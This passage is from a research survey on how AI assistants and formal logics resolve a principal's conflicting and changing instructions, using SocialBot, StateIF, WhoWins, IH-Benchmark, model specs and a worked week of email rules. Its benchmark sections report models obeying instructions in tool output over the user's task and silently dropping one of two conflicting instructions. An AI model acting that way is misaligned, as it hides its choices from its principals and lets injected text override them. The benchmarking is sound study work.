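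Erasing narrow permissions is harder to defend, even for privacy. Suppose Karli has allowed SocialBot to tell emergency doctors about her allergies. Years later, annoyed with an insurer, she says, "Do not share my medical records." SocialBot is then no longer allowed to tell the doctors about her allergies, and in an emergency, withholding information can do as much permanent harm as disclosing it. Before accepting such a ban, an agent could list the permissions the ban would cancel.

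In ordinary tasks, keeping old bans is often a nuisance. For example, a principal tells an assistant not to order lunch from a Thai restaurant because the kitchen is being repaired, and a month later says, "You may order from any restaurant you like." An assistant with SocialBot's logic would keep avoiding the Thai restaurant, perhaps for years, and the principal might never notice. Here it seems better to let the newer instruction prevail, because a disappointing lunch does little harm. For payments or deleting files, the argument for keeping old privacy bans applies again. A specification could therefore decide whether an old ban survives by how easily someone can undo the act.

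An experiment with file permissions suggests that no fixed priority among rules suits every change. In *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability*, Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2009) gave 54 students tasks on a simulated file server. All of them used the same display, but some worked under a method that put specific rules first, and others under the Windows method, which lets a group's ban override a member's own permission.

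| Task | Specific rules first | Windows method |
|---|---|---|
| Add Charles to a barred group but keep his own access | 56% correct | 6% correct |
| The opposite goal, for a user named Kent | 50% correct | 88% correct |
| Give Jana access despite a group's ban | 89% correct | 11% correct |

The researchers set the goals, so the results don't show how often people want to keep old exceptions. But the Jana task shows why it is useful to be able to overcome a ban with one specific permission. SocialBot allows this if the user knows which ban to overcome.

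HL7's *Resource Consent*, a draft standard for health records, avoids the problem of forgotten bans by keeping a patient's choices in one structured document. The document starts from "permit" or "deny" and adds exceptions, which can have their own exceptions. If several exceptions match, the first one listed applies. Karli would change her rules by revising or replacing the document. A new document that only permitted sharing would contain no old bans, but she would have to restate any exceptions she wanted to keep. *EP-Mem* (2026) describes an agent memory that similarly combines general privacy levels with lists of exceptions for particular people.

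### What the 1,536 dialogues tested

Olson and colleagues tested SocialBot on preferences about food, drink and academic topics. In each dialogue, one user states two preferences and two rules, and another user then asks what the first one likes. The researchers built 1,536 dialogues to cover every permutation of their conflict types, preferences, rules and questions, and wrote the correct responses themselves. SocialBot gave the correct response in every dialogue.

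They calculate that random guessing among five possible responses would almost never achieve this, but a program with fixed rules wouldn't be expected to guess. The result is good evidence that the implementation follows the calculus for two rules at a time. It doesn't cover longer series, such as Karli's three instructions or the series in which an old ban reappears.

It also does not show that users would agree with the answers. In one dialogue, Plato says that he likes juice and soda. He then says, "Do not share my preferences about drinks with Socrates," and then, "You may share my preferences about juice." When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the correct response is "I can't say." But a real user might well have meant the second rule as an exception to the first.

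*Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) compares a system's decisions with people's own. The system, ARIEL, uses a language model to rank kinds of data by sensitivity and recipients by trust, and then applies fixed rules. For example, if someone gave a bank their full Social Security number, ARIEL infers that they would also give it part of the number. The paper tests ARIEL on unseen answers from 802 survey participants. On one dataset, ARIEL with GPT-5 made 40.6% less error on approvals, measured by F1 score, than the same model reasoning without the rules. ARIEL counts a user's past decisions as votes and asks the user when there is no majority. But it ignores the dates of those decisions, so if a user has changed their mind, their earlier answers could outvote their later ones. SocialBot's time stamps prevent this in a direct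 conflict.

The test also provides little evidence about free language, since SocialBot accepts only a limited range of sentences. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) gives an example of a mistranslation in which a sentence lets someone see only a patient's medical identifier, but the resulting rule opens the whole record. In SocialBot, such a mistake would also change which rules are narrower than others and so affect later conflicts. Wessner (2026), in *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)*, found that the best language models translated requests into policies with up to 96.9% accuracy in small computer networks, while some fell below 20% as the networks grew. A different design raised accuracy in larger networks to as much as 98.7%.

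SocialBot can reveal that a user has a preference by refusing to share it. It answers "I don't know" if the user has stated no preference, and "Sorry I can't say" if the user has stated one that it may not share. This hardly matters for a taste in drinks, but if SocialBot handled prescriptions the same way, Karli's husband would learn from the second reply that she was taking some medication.

### Limits of the logic

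Olson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of action on artificial data, and that SocialBot can't weigh the rules of several people against each other. It also needs background knowledge to work out which acts a rule covers. Suppose Karli lets SocialBot tell her husband her prescriptions but forbids it to tell him her health conditions. If she takes insulin, naming the prescription suggests she has diabetes. SocialBot could detect the conflict only if its knowledge base linked insulin to diabetes.

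Like Cedar, the logic can permit an act but can't require it, so it treats "must" as "may". Karli said that the agent must share her health conditions with her children, but if they never asked, the agent could stay silent without breaking any of its rules.

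## Language models given instructions that change

SocialBot applies fixed rules to stored records. Most AI assistants instead run on large language models, which take in a conversation as text and generate a reply. If that text contains several weeks of a principal's instructions, the model has to infer which of them still apply. Two studies from late 2026 are relevant to how well models do this. One trains models to write down the status of every instruction before they answer. The other keeps the wording of conflicting instructions fixed and measures how their delivery affects which one a model follows.

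### Six states and seven kinds of change

Yang (2026), in *When Instructions Change*, argues that models in long conversations fail mainly because they lose track of which instructions are in force, and less because they choose badly between instructions that conflict. Yang's method, StateIF, treats each instruction as an object that records its text, its source, the turn in which it first appeared, how long or under what condition it applies, and which later instruction last changed it. The object also has one of six statuses:

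- *Active:* the model must follow it.
- *Superseded:* a newer instruction or a temporary exception has taken its place.
- *Revoked:* the user has withdrawn it.
- *Expired:* its period has ended.
- *Dormant:* its condition does not currently hold.
- *Conflict:* it has lost to an instruction from a higher-ranked source, such as the company that runs the assistant.

Seven kinds of change determine the status. The examples here are about the weekly report.

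| Change | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Add | "Use tables." | The instruction becomes active. |
| Override | "Write it in English from now on, not French." | The instruction to use French becomes superseded. |
| Revoke | "You can stop adding a summary." | The instruction to add a summary becomes revoked. |
| Except | "Skip the tables this week." | The instruction to use tables becomes superseded, then active again next week. |
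| Conditional | "If sales fall, put the figures first." | The instruction stays dormant until sales fall. |
| Reaffirm | "Keep using tables." | Nothing changes. |
| Expire | June arrives, after "Use the draft logo until June." | The instruction to use the draft logo becomes expired. |

Revocation resembles abrogation, and a temporary exception resembles suspension. Nothing in the table corresponds to annulment, because the statuses determine only what the next reply must do.

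Yang uses the statuses to distinguish two errors. An *omission* violates an instruction that is still in force, as when the assistant leaves out the tables in an ordinary week. *Residue* is a sign, such as a summary the principal no longer wants, that the model is still following an instruction that is no longer in force. A test that only counts satisfied instructions can't detect residue.

The distinction also explains why Yang rejects treating a revoked instruction as one with very low priority. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a risk note whenever a price comes up and later withdraws the request. A low-priority instruction is overridden only when another instruction conflicts with it. No other instruction conflicts with this request, so a model that only ranked it last would keep adding the note. The argument is convincing, and it applies to any system that can rank rules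 but not remove them.

The statuses don't determine which instruction a message affects. After "write it in French", "use tables" and "don't do both", someone still has to decide whether the first or second instruction is superseded. One of the twelve types of conflict Yang lists is instructions that cannot all be satisfied. But the status "conflict" covers only conflicts between sources of different rank, so no status marks two instructions from the same user as deadlocked.

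### How StateIF trains a model

Three language-model agents produce the training data by simulating conversations of 30 turns. One plays the user and changes the instructions, sometimes hiding the change in a double negative or deep inside a longer message. Another keeps the table of instructions and checks it for mistakes, such as a temporary exception recorded as a revocation. The third writes the replies. About 12,900 examples remained after filtering.

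The training has two stages:

1. The model learns to begin its reasoning by writing out the current status of each instruction, and only then to plan its answer. It has to reconstruct the statuses from the conversation at every turn, because it doesn't see what it wrote before.
2. The model generates several replies to the same conversation, and a training program rewards the better ones. The main part of the reward is

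R = (share of active instructions satisfied) − λ × (share of dead instructions still followed)

Here λ sets the size of the penalty for residue. Some instructions, such as those the latest message changed, count for more than others. The program also rewards an accurate list of statuses and penalises repetition and invented instructions.

Residue is hard to measure when the dead instruction was a ban. If a user withdraws "do not use the first person", a reply without the word "I" doesn't show that the model is still obeying it. Yang therefore excludes pure prohibitions from the penalty, and they make up 37.8% of all dead instructions in the data. The penalty wouldn't apply to an assistant that keeps avoiding evening email after the principal has lifted the ban, and the principal might not notice the behavior either.

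### Gains at three model sizes

Yang trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models in three sizes and tested them on five public benchmarks with nine metrics in all. The table gives the results in percentage points. The last two columns show how far the share of fully correct turns fell over 30 turns on SEQUOR, a benchmark in which users add and replace requirements.

| Parameters | Average gain | Gain on multi-turn metrics | Gain on single-turn metrics | Decline without StateIF | Decline with StateIF |
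|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 6.4 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 billion | 10.3 | 11.1 | 8.7 | 15.9 | 3.0 |
| 32 billion | 12.7 | 14.7 | 8.6 | 32.5 | 3.0 |

Size alone did not prevent the decline. Without the training, the largest of the three models started with the best score on SEQUOR and finished with the worst.

The smaller decline is good evidence that the method helps models keep up with a changing list. But the method also improves single-turn results, so part of the gain doesn't come from handling change better. The comparisons also don't separate the effect of the status table from that of the rest of the training. One check is to compare StateIF with ImpRIF, a method for single complex requests, on the same 32-billion-parameter model. StateIF beat ImpRIF by 6.1 points on the strictest metric of SysBench, which tests whether models keep to a system message over several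 turns. It lost by 6.9 points on MultiChallenge, where, as Yang points out, nobody withdraws an instruction. The benchmarks mostly count satisfied requirements, so they measure a drop in omissions more directly than a drop in residue.

### The same words in different places

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, study how models handle conflicting instructions when they have not been trained to do so. The usual way to resolve conflicts between sources is an instruction hierarchy, which Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. It ranks the system message, where a company puts its rules for the assistant, above the user's messages, and those above text that a tool returns. Benchmarks show that models often break this ranking, but usually do not show why, because moving an instruction from one source to another changes its position, official role and label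 at the same time.

The WhoWins benchmark separates the three. It has 1,080 scenarios, each with up to five instructions that no reply can satisfy together, such as "Name every field in camelCase" and "Name every field in kebab-case." The wording stays fixed while the instructions move between the system message, a user message, a tool result and a note saved from an earlier session. The study covers 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They come from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families and have 0.6 to 122 billion parameters. The Qwen models ran with and without "thinking", the written reasoning that precedes an answer. In total, the study collected 1,887,356 replies from 26 configurations. Unless stated otherwise, the percentages count only replies that followed one of the instructions.

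The comparison between a user's line and a saved note is the closest to a principal's new instruction conflicting with a standing rule. When both were in one message, the models followed the first line 72 to 95% of the time, somewhat like a firewall that applies the first matching rule. When they came in separate messages, the first line's share fell by 20 to 61 points, and the models favored the later message in 16 of the 26 configurations. Adding a new rule at the bottom of an old list could therefore have the opposite effect from sending it separately.

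Qwen 3 followed the later of two conflicting instructions less often when both came before the task than when the task came first or between them. Laddha and colleagues suggest that an instruction after the task may look like a correction. None of the instructions included a phrase such as "from now on", so the study doesn't test how models handle an announced change of mind.

### Rules in the system message

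A rule in the system message should prevail under the instruction hierarchy, but only gpt-oss usually followed the rule when a conflicting line came after it.

| Family | Wins for a rule sent first in the system message | Wins for the later of two lines from the other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 6.07–17.35% | 69.36–89.05% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 11.66–41.50% | 59.77–80.52% |
| gpt-oss | 62.94% and 75.73% | 51.37% and 57.86% |

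OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow a ranking of sources, which may explain the difference, though the families differ in other ways too. When replies in which the model took no action are also counted, the system-message rule prevailed less often, in 34.57% of replies from the smaller gpt-oss model and 51.03% from the larger.

When the task was to call a tool or write a file, the same rule worked less well in the system message than as labelled text in a user message. The drop appeared in all 26 configurations and ranged from 6 to 49 points. The system role may not be the cause, because the chat formats place tool descriptions next to the system message. No configuration showed the drop in formatting tasks, which offered no tools for the task. Designers should still test where a standing rule works best instead of assuming that it is the system message.

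### Declared priorities and unmentioned conflicts

One experiment gave each instruction a priority number from 1 to 6 and told the model that the lower number takes precedence. Any of the prioritized logics would apply this rule to two directly contradictory commands without error. Most Qwen models followed the ranking more often with thinking than without it. The largest Qwen 3.5 model, for instance, followed it in 75.67% of replies without thinking and 95.44% with thinking.

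The 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model with thinking had the best result, 98.51%. Counting replies that followed neither instruction as failures lowers its success rate to 87.08%. On that count, the data rule out a 95% success rate for every model, even with only two levels of priority. An explicit ranking helps a lot, but these models don't apply it reliably enough for a principal to treat it as a guarantee.

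In every configuration, at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged. The researchers searched for fixed keywords, so they may have missed unusual wording. The count would also exclude a reply that only asked which instruction to follow, because it follows neither. When the model did follow one instruction, a principal reading the reply would generally not learn that it had dropped the other.

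### Evidence on hosted models

WhoWins includes no closed models, which companies offer only through their own services, such as Claude, Gemini and the main GPT models. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, 19 of them closed. On average, they followed the system's rule over a conflicting user request in 84.6% of cases, and the user's task over a conflicting instruction in a tool's output in 69.6%.

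| Model | System rule against user request | User's task against tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |

The best of these models seem to follow the hierarchy far more reliably than most of those in WhoWins, although the tests differ and all three models now have successors. Average compliance on the same scenarios rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system message added clauses against attempts to override its rule. Models also complied less often with a total ban on tools (53.2%) than with a ban on one tool (89.5%).

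Each of these tests contains a single user message, so no user changes their mind. Yang also compared the largest StateIF model with proprietary frontier models, and it came seventh of nine on SysBench, 3.2 points behind the best. Neither comparison measures how often a current frontier model keeps following an instruction that its user has withdrawn.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should treat instructions. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, each instruction has a level of authority, and the model should give priority to higher levels. One user's successive instructions all have the same level, so this rule doesn't decide between them. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, explicit instructions then prevail over implicit ones, and if that doesn't settle the conflict, later instructions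 prevail over earlier ones. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes to the Model Spec in August 2026, but none of the listed changes concerns this order.

*Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to show how much interpretation the order still requires. A user asks for a summary of the morning's emails and says that it must leave out senders' names for privacy. After reading the summary, the user asks who sent the email about the project deadline. If the question is an explicit request for a name, it is the later of two explicit instructions, and the model should answer. If it only implies an exception to the privacy rule, the explicit rule takes priority, and the model should refuse.

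Answering seems right, since the user plainly wants the name. It is unclear from the order whether tomorrow's summary may then include names. In StateIF's terms, the question is most naturally read as a temporary exception, so the ban would apply again after one reply.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. Its *Claude's new constitution* describes a document on how its model Claude should deal with its "principals", which are Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and users. The company reasons that a model can handle new situations better by generalising from broad principles than by mechanically following specific rules. As Shany notes in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, many parts of the document offer principles instead of clear-cut rules, although it also ranks priorities and contains some hard constraints. On this approach, whether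 the question about the sender lifts the privacy rule depends mainly on what the user is likely to want.

A published order of priority also doesn't guarantee that a model's priorities are stable in practice. Tang and colleagues argue that these priorities can change with the context and can even form a cycle, in which A prevails over B, B over C, and C over A. No ranking of rules could describe a model with such a cycle.

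### From sentences to deontic formulas

A formal system could supply a stable order, but something has to translate the principal's sentences into its notation. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can recognise what follows from English statements about obligation and permission, which such a translator must be able to do. It covers five models and uses problems with everyday, implausible and nonsense content. The best model, GPT-4o, got 84.22% right on the basic deontic patterns when given no examples and 97.03% when given one example of each pattern.

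Most models did badly at inferring "permitted" from "obligatory", which axiom D guarantees. Some of these errors may reflect the wording of the test more than poor reasoning. For instance, GPT-4o did not accept that people who must look after their health "can choose to" do so, because it took the phrase to mean that doing so is optional, as many English speakers would. The models also tended to accept Ross's inference from "You must tell the truth" to "You must tell the truth or lie". Standard deontic logic allows this inference, but the researchers marked it wrong because it conflicts with ordinary judgement.

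Errors with negation are more serious for an agent with changing rules. Suppose first-year students must submit assignments and Mia is not a first-year student. It doesn't follow that Mia has no duty to submit them, because another rule may require it. GPT-4o was relatively weak on this pattern. An assistant that made the same mistake would conclude that it may send invoices to contractors once the invoices are no longer confidential, even if a separate rule still forbids it.

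Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, go on to actual translation. Their system has to show that a conclusion follows from a premise and an explanation, all written in English. It works in four steps:

1. A language model translates the text into formulas.
2. A program checks their syntax and whether the premises are consistent.
3. An automated prover looks for a proof.
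4. If it finds none, the model revises the explanation using the prover's feedback and tries again, up to three times.

The researchers tested this with two models and four logics on 103 examples, many from medical ethics. In one, a feverish, confused patient refuses life-saving treatment. The explanation has to show that respect for autonomy does not count against treatment here, since the refusal isn't an autonomous decision.

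First-order logic, the general-purpose logic of mathematics, led to fewer syntax errors but also fewer verified explanations. Two deontic logics that can express what someone ought to do after breaking a rule led to more syntax errors. GPT-4o achieved the best result, 77.67%, with KD, another name for standard deontic logic.

Despite its success, KD is unsuitable for a principal's rule base that may contain conflicts, because its axiom D would make the consistency check reject the two conflicting obligations about the 7 pm email. The choice of logic therefore needs to depend on whether the rules may conflict, as well as on how easily a model can write formulas in it.

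As with Cedar, a proof doesn't show that the formulas match the original text, especially since the model may rewrite the explanation between attempts. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best. Newer models should make fewer syntax and negation errors, but the principal's sentence will often still have several reasonable translations into logic.

### Leaving updates to judgement or storing the rules

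Messages are hard to translate into formal rules, which is a good reason to leave updates to the model's judgement. People seldom announce that they are revoking a rule or making an exception. The question "who was the sender?" doesn't mention privacy, yet most readers can tell what the user wants. A rule store still requires this interpretation, because someone has to classify the message before the store can change. Literal readings can also do harm. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes every file after a request to "clean up my desktop".

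An explicit store lets the principal see how the assistant interpreted an instruction. If the assistant records "Skip the tables this week" as a revocation, the principal can read the entry and correct it before next week's report. When a model relies on judgement alone, the principal may see only a report without tables, and judging by the WhoWins results, the reply would rarely explain why. Those results also show that the outcome can depend on where an instruction appears, which a principal has no reason to think about. The decline on SEQUOR took only 30 turns, and standing rules have to last much longer.

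A wrong entry in a store keeps affecting the assistant's behaviour until someone notices it, whereas a model that rereads the conversation has another chance to interpret it correctly.

Several designs combine the two. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo et al., 2026) trains one model to write records about a user for a separate agent that carries out the tasks. Each record contains a claim, the evidence for it, the situations it covers, and a status of active, superseded or retracted. An order for oat milk "for this delivery only" therefore doesn't become a general preference. If the user withdraws a preference for spicy food, its record is kept but marked as retracted, with the number of the message in which the user withdrew it. On a benchmark of deliveries, restaurant visits and travel bookings, agents with these records did better than agents with the full history. This result supports keeping explicit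 records, though the work concerns preferences more than commands.

HabitusMem rewrites its records from the log of past messages whenever the log or the request changes, much as StateIF reconstructs its list at every turn. An early misreading therefore needn't last, but a rule's status may change from one request to the next without any new instruction from the principal. The log may also be too long for the model that writes the records. In one test, the system handled this by keeping only the beginning of the log, so it could keep an instruction but lose the later message that cancelled it.

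Kumiho keeps its entries between requests, so they change only when something updates them. AgentCore Policy lets a model draft rules that a separate program enforces, but only for acts the program can allow or refuse. For a standing rule about reports, the model could propose a dated entry such as "tables: suspended for this week, because of Monday's message". The principal could confirm it in a few seconds, and the assistant would not have to work out the rule's status again from a year of messages.

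## One week of instructions under each framework

Suppose one principal sends an assistant a message every morning for a week:

1. Monday: "Don't email clients after 6 pm."
2. Tuesday: "Answer every question from Acme within an hour."
3. Wednesday: "You may email Acme in the evening this week."
4. Thursday: "Forget what I said about evenings."
5. Friday: "No evening emails to anyone, after all."

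Acme, a client, asks a question at 7 pm each day. The assistant has no phone number for Acme, so it can only answer in time by email. On Monday the email is forbidden under every framework, because the ban is the only rule. From Tuesday on, the frameworks lead to different results.

### Tuesday

The 7 pm conflict recurs on Tuesday. In standard deontic logic, this conflict makes everything obligatory. If the commands are unranked, the skeptical reading gives neither duty and the credulous reading gives both.

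Ranking the two rules would settle the conflict, and all the procedures for ranked commands would settle it the same way. Greedy, Reduction and Optimization agree here because the facts alone trigger both rules. They disagreed about O'Reilly because one order triggered another. The last-link and weakest-link principles also agree, since each argument uses only one rule. If newer rules take priority, the assistant must email Acme. Giving priority to narrower rules doesn't settle the conflict, because neither rule is narrower than the other. One covers all clients in the evening, and the other covers Acme at all hours.

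In temporal defeasible logic, neither duty is provable until someone ranks one rule above the other. The ranking can vary by date. In an example from Governatori and Rotolo, based on Queensland's 2007 water restrictions, on Mondays the ban on watering gardens outranks the permission for odd-numbered houses, but on Tuesdays the permission prevails. A principal could similarly let the one-hour rule prevail only on certain evenings.

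In AGM theory, revision always accepts the newest input, but this does not guarantee that Tuesday's rule overrides Monday's. If we treat the two rules as statements, they are consistent as long as Acme asks nothing after 6 pm, so adding the second removes nothing. The conflict appears only at 7 pm, when the newest input is the fact that Acme has asked. Revision keeps that fact and gives up Monday's rule, Tuesday's rule or both, depending on the selection function. Governatori and Rotolo object to letting facts change rules in this way, because the facts of a case are meant to be used in applying the rules.

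The operators for repeated revision do favour Tuesday's message. To use them, we rank four outcomes for an evening when Acme has asked a question: the assistant emails both Acme and other clients, Acme only, others only, or nobody.

- After Monday: nobody > both = Acme only = others only
- After Tuesday: both = Acme only > nobody > others only

Natural, lexicographic and restrained revision all give these rankings. The assistant must email Acme, but "both" now ties with "Acme only", so the ban on emailing other clients in the evening has lapsed as well. This follows from the Darwiche–Pearl postulate C2, because the assistant stored Monday's message as one statement about all clients and Tuesday's message contradicts it. If the assistant had stored a separate ban for each client, lexicographic and restrained revision would have kept the bans for the other clients.

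In Lewis's game, Tuesday's command causes no trouble in the morning, because the sphere still contains courses of events in which Acme asks nothing in the evening. For the same reason, Lewis's optional device of a tacit permission before a command isn't used. At 7 pm those courses become inaccessible, and no permissible course is left. Every command is then trivially true and every permission false, much as in a deontic explosion. *A problem about permission* offers no advice for this case, since Lewis says we have no idea how the servant should make the best of it.

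Cedar denies the email because a ban overrides any permission. SocialBot's result depends on how it stores the words "after 6 pm". If it stores them as part of the forbidden act, Monday's ban and Tuesday's rule only partly overlap, and the ban takes precedence. If it stores them as context, the ban covers all emails to clients and Tuesday's rule is a newer, narrower exception, so the assistant may send the email.

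### Wednesday

Wednesday's permission changes nothing if newer rules take priority, or under repeated revision, because under both methods the assistant already had to email Acme. But the principal presumably sent the permission because the ban still seemed to cover Acme. This is some evidence against both methods' result for Tuesday, and neither has a way to take it into account.

In most of the other frameworks the permission matters, but they differ on whether the assistant *may* email or *must*. If the permission makes an exception to Monday's ban, nothing opposes the one-hour rule any longer and the assistant must email. Temporal defeasible logic can produce this result by replacing Monday's rule with a version that excludes Acme until the end of the week. It gives a different result if someone writes the permission as a defeater, a rule that only blocks conclusions:

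1. The defeater blocks the ban's conclusion, so "don't email" is not provable.
2. The one-hour rule supports "email", but the ban still counts as a rule against it.
3. Only a stronger rule that itself supports emailing could overcome the ban, and a defeater supports nothing. So "email" is not provable either.

The assistant may then email Acme but has no duty to, although the principal has never withdrawn the one-hour rule. Someone must decide what a permission does before a logic that accepts only commands can use it. Liao and colleagues leave permissions out of their three procedures because including them would add considerable complexity.

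Under the AGM theory, Wednesday's result depends on Tuesday's selection. If the assistant kept the one-hour rule and gave up the ban, the permission has nothing to remove, and the assistant must email. If it kept the ban and gave up the one-hour rule, the permission lifts the ban for Acme, but the assistant no longer has a duty to answer.

In Lewis's game, permission to email Acme this week has the odd effect of also excusing what the assistant did on Tuesday evening, even if it stayed silent. Whatever it did then broke a command, so by Wednesday every course of events still open contains a breach and lies outside the sphere. The permission has to bring some of these courses back in, and all of them contain Tuesday's breach. Lewis left open which ones come back in.

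Yang's StateIF records the permission as a temporary exception. It marks Monday's ban as superseded, keeps the one-hour rule active, and restores the ban next week. Since StateIF gives each instruction a single status, the exception would also allow evening emails to other clients unless the assistant had stored the ban on emailing Acme separately.

SocialBot allows the email no matter how it stored "after 6 pm", because the permission is newer and narrower than the ban. Cedar still denies the email until someone edits the ban.

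### Thursday

"Forget what I said about evenings" could cover three things:

- *Monday's ban only.* The one-hour rule then has no opponent.
- *Monday's ban and Wednesday's permission.* The result for Acme is the same.
- *Wednesday's permission only*, as the last thing the principal said about evenings. The ban then applies to Acme again, and the assistant is back in Tuesday's conflict.

*Forgetting complex propositions* (2015) draws a related distinction between forgetting a statement and forgetting *whether* it is true. Someone who forgets whether it is true also loses any knowledge that it is false. By analogy, the first reading amounts to forgetting the ban, and the second to forgetting whether there is a ban. Another approach removes a topic from the vocabulary. Applied to "evening", it would delete Monday's and Wednesday's messages and keep Tuesday's, which doesn't mention evenings.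 According to *Forgetting Formulas and Signature Elements in Epistemic States* (2021), James Delgrande argues that contraction should not count as forgetting, although it is the obvious way to carry out the first reading.

If newer rules come first, the assistant must email Acme under all three readings, since Tuesday's rule already outranks the ban. The repeated-revision operators also require the email, but forgetting can still affect what they do later. Suppose the assistant deletes Monday's message from the series and recomputes the ranking:

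- With Monday's message: both = Acme only > nobody > others only
- Without it: both = Acme only > nobody = others only

If Friday's message had been only "Don't email Acme this evening", the first ranking would have brought back the ban on emailing other clients, while the second would have left those emails open. Liberatore (2025), in *Forgetting in short and heterogeneous sequences of belief revisions*, calls a revision redundant if deleting it leaves the whole ranking unchanged, so Monday's message is not redundant, even though deleting it would not change Thursday's duties. Checking for redundancy is coNP-hard even for two lexicographic revisions, so no known method is fast in every case. But Liberatore gives a fast method for two revisions by Horn formulas, a simple class that includes these two messages.

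SocialBot never deletes a rule, so someone has to restate "forget" as a permission or a ban. In Cedar, someone has to choose which policies to delete. Deleting Monday's ban lets the email through if a permit policy still covers it. Deleting only Wednesday's permission leaves the ban in force.

### Friday

Friday's ban conflicts with the one-hour rule just as Monday's did, but this time the ban is newer. If newer rules take priority, the assistant must not email. All three operators for repeated revision give the same result. Cedar denies the email, as it did on Tuesday. SocialBot also forbids it, because the new ban defeats Tuesday's rule whether it covers that rule completely or only overlaps with it. SocialBot's default for acts the principal has never mentioned makes no difference this week, because a stated rule always covers the email.

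Wednesday's permission may still be in force on Friday if Thursday's message withdrew only the earlier ban. The permission is then narrower and older than Friday's ban, so specificity favours the permission and recency favours the ban. Maranhão and colleagues found the same clash in the dispute over road margins. The words "to anyone" and "after all" suggest that the principal wants the newer rule to prevail, but someone has to interpret them that way.

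"After all" also suggests that the principal thought evening emails were allowed on Thursday. This counts against the reading that "forget" withdrew only the permission, but the assistant learns it a day too late.

### The email sent on Tuesday

Most of these frameworks let us evaluate Tuesday's email only by the rules as they stood that evening. Temporal defeasible logic also lets us evaluate it from the standpoint of a later day. If the principal had ranked the ban above the one-hour rule, the email would have been a breach when the assistant sent it.

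- On Wednesday, "this week" could cover the days since Monday. If someone dates the exception from Monday, the email was allowed from Wednesday's standpoint.
- On Thursday, "forget" could mean abrogation, which leaves the breach in place, or annulment, which removes it.
- On Friday, "after all" could mean a new ban from Friday on, or it could cancel Thursday's annulment and restore the breach.

The same email can therefore be a breach on Tuesday, proper on Thursday and a breach again on Friday.

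### The results in one table

A question mark means the framework gives no answer until someone supplies whatever is listed after the mark. "Must", "may" and "must not" refer to emailing Acme between 7 and 8 pm. "Forget" stands for a reading of Thursday's message.

| Framework | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday | Was Tuesday's email a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deontic logic | everything is obligatory | everything is obligatory | ? removal of a premise by hand | everything is obligatory | every answer follows |
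| Unranked commands, skeptical | no duty either way | ? effect of a permission | ? "forget" | no duty either way | no |
| Unranked commands, credulous | must and must not | ? effect of a permission | ? "forget" | must and must not | yes, but so was silence |
| Ranked commands, newest first | must | must | must | must not | no |
| Ranked commands, narrowest first | ? ranking | must | ? "forget" | ? "forget" and ranking | ? ranking |
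| AGM revision | ? selection | ? Tuesday's selection | ? Tuesday's selection and "forget" | ? selection | ? selection |
| Lewis's game | nothing is allowed | ? which courses to add | ? "forget" and which courses to add | nothing is allowed | yes, but so was silence |
| Temporal defeasible logic | ? ranking | ? form of the permission | ? "forget" | ? ranking | ? ranking and "forget" |
| Repeated revision | must | must | must | must not | no |
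| Cedar | must not | must not | ? "forget" | must not | yes, but Cedar would have blocked it |
| SocialBot | ? storage of "after 6 pm" | may | ? "forget" | must not | ? storage of "after 6 pm" |
| StateIF | ? which rule is superseded | must | ? "forget" | ? which rule is superseded | ? which rule is superseded |

### Where the differences come from

Tuesday and Friday have the same conflict in opposite orders, so comparing the two columns shows whether a framework takes dates into account. The answer reverses only under newest-first ranking and repeated revision, which agree all week because both let the latest message prevail. Lewis's game gives the same answer on both days because successive commands narrow the sphere by intersection, and the order of intersections doesn't matter. Cedar's answer also stays the same, because any ban beats any permission. It agrees with newest-first ranking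 on Friday only because the last message was a ban. SocialBot uses dates only when one rule covers everything the other does.

The logic is also why the rows for Cedar and SocialBot have no "must", since neither can require an act.

Other differences come from the encoding. SocialBot's answer for Tuesday depends on where it stores three words, and temporal defeasible logic gives "must" or "may" on Wednesday depending on the form of the permission. The Thursday column has the most question marks, and most of them come from the wording of the principal's message. If the message had been "Monday's ban no longer applies from today", unranked commands, narrowest-first ranking, temporal defeasible logic and StateIF would all give "must", and Cedar would give "may". The AGM theory would still need Tuesday's selection, and Lewis's game would still need a principle for adding courses of events.

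Clearer wording helps less with Friday's command. "No evening emails to anyone, even to answer Acme" would be both newer and narrower than Tuesday's rule, so both kinds of ranking would forbid the email. The unranked logics would still produce a conflict, because they can't use the fact that one command is newer or narrower than another.
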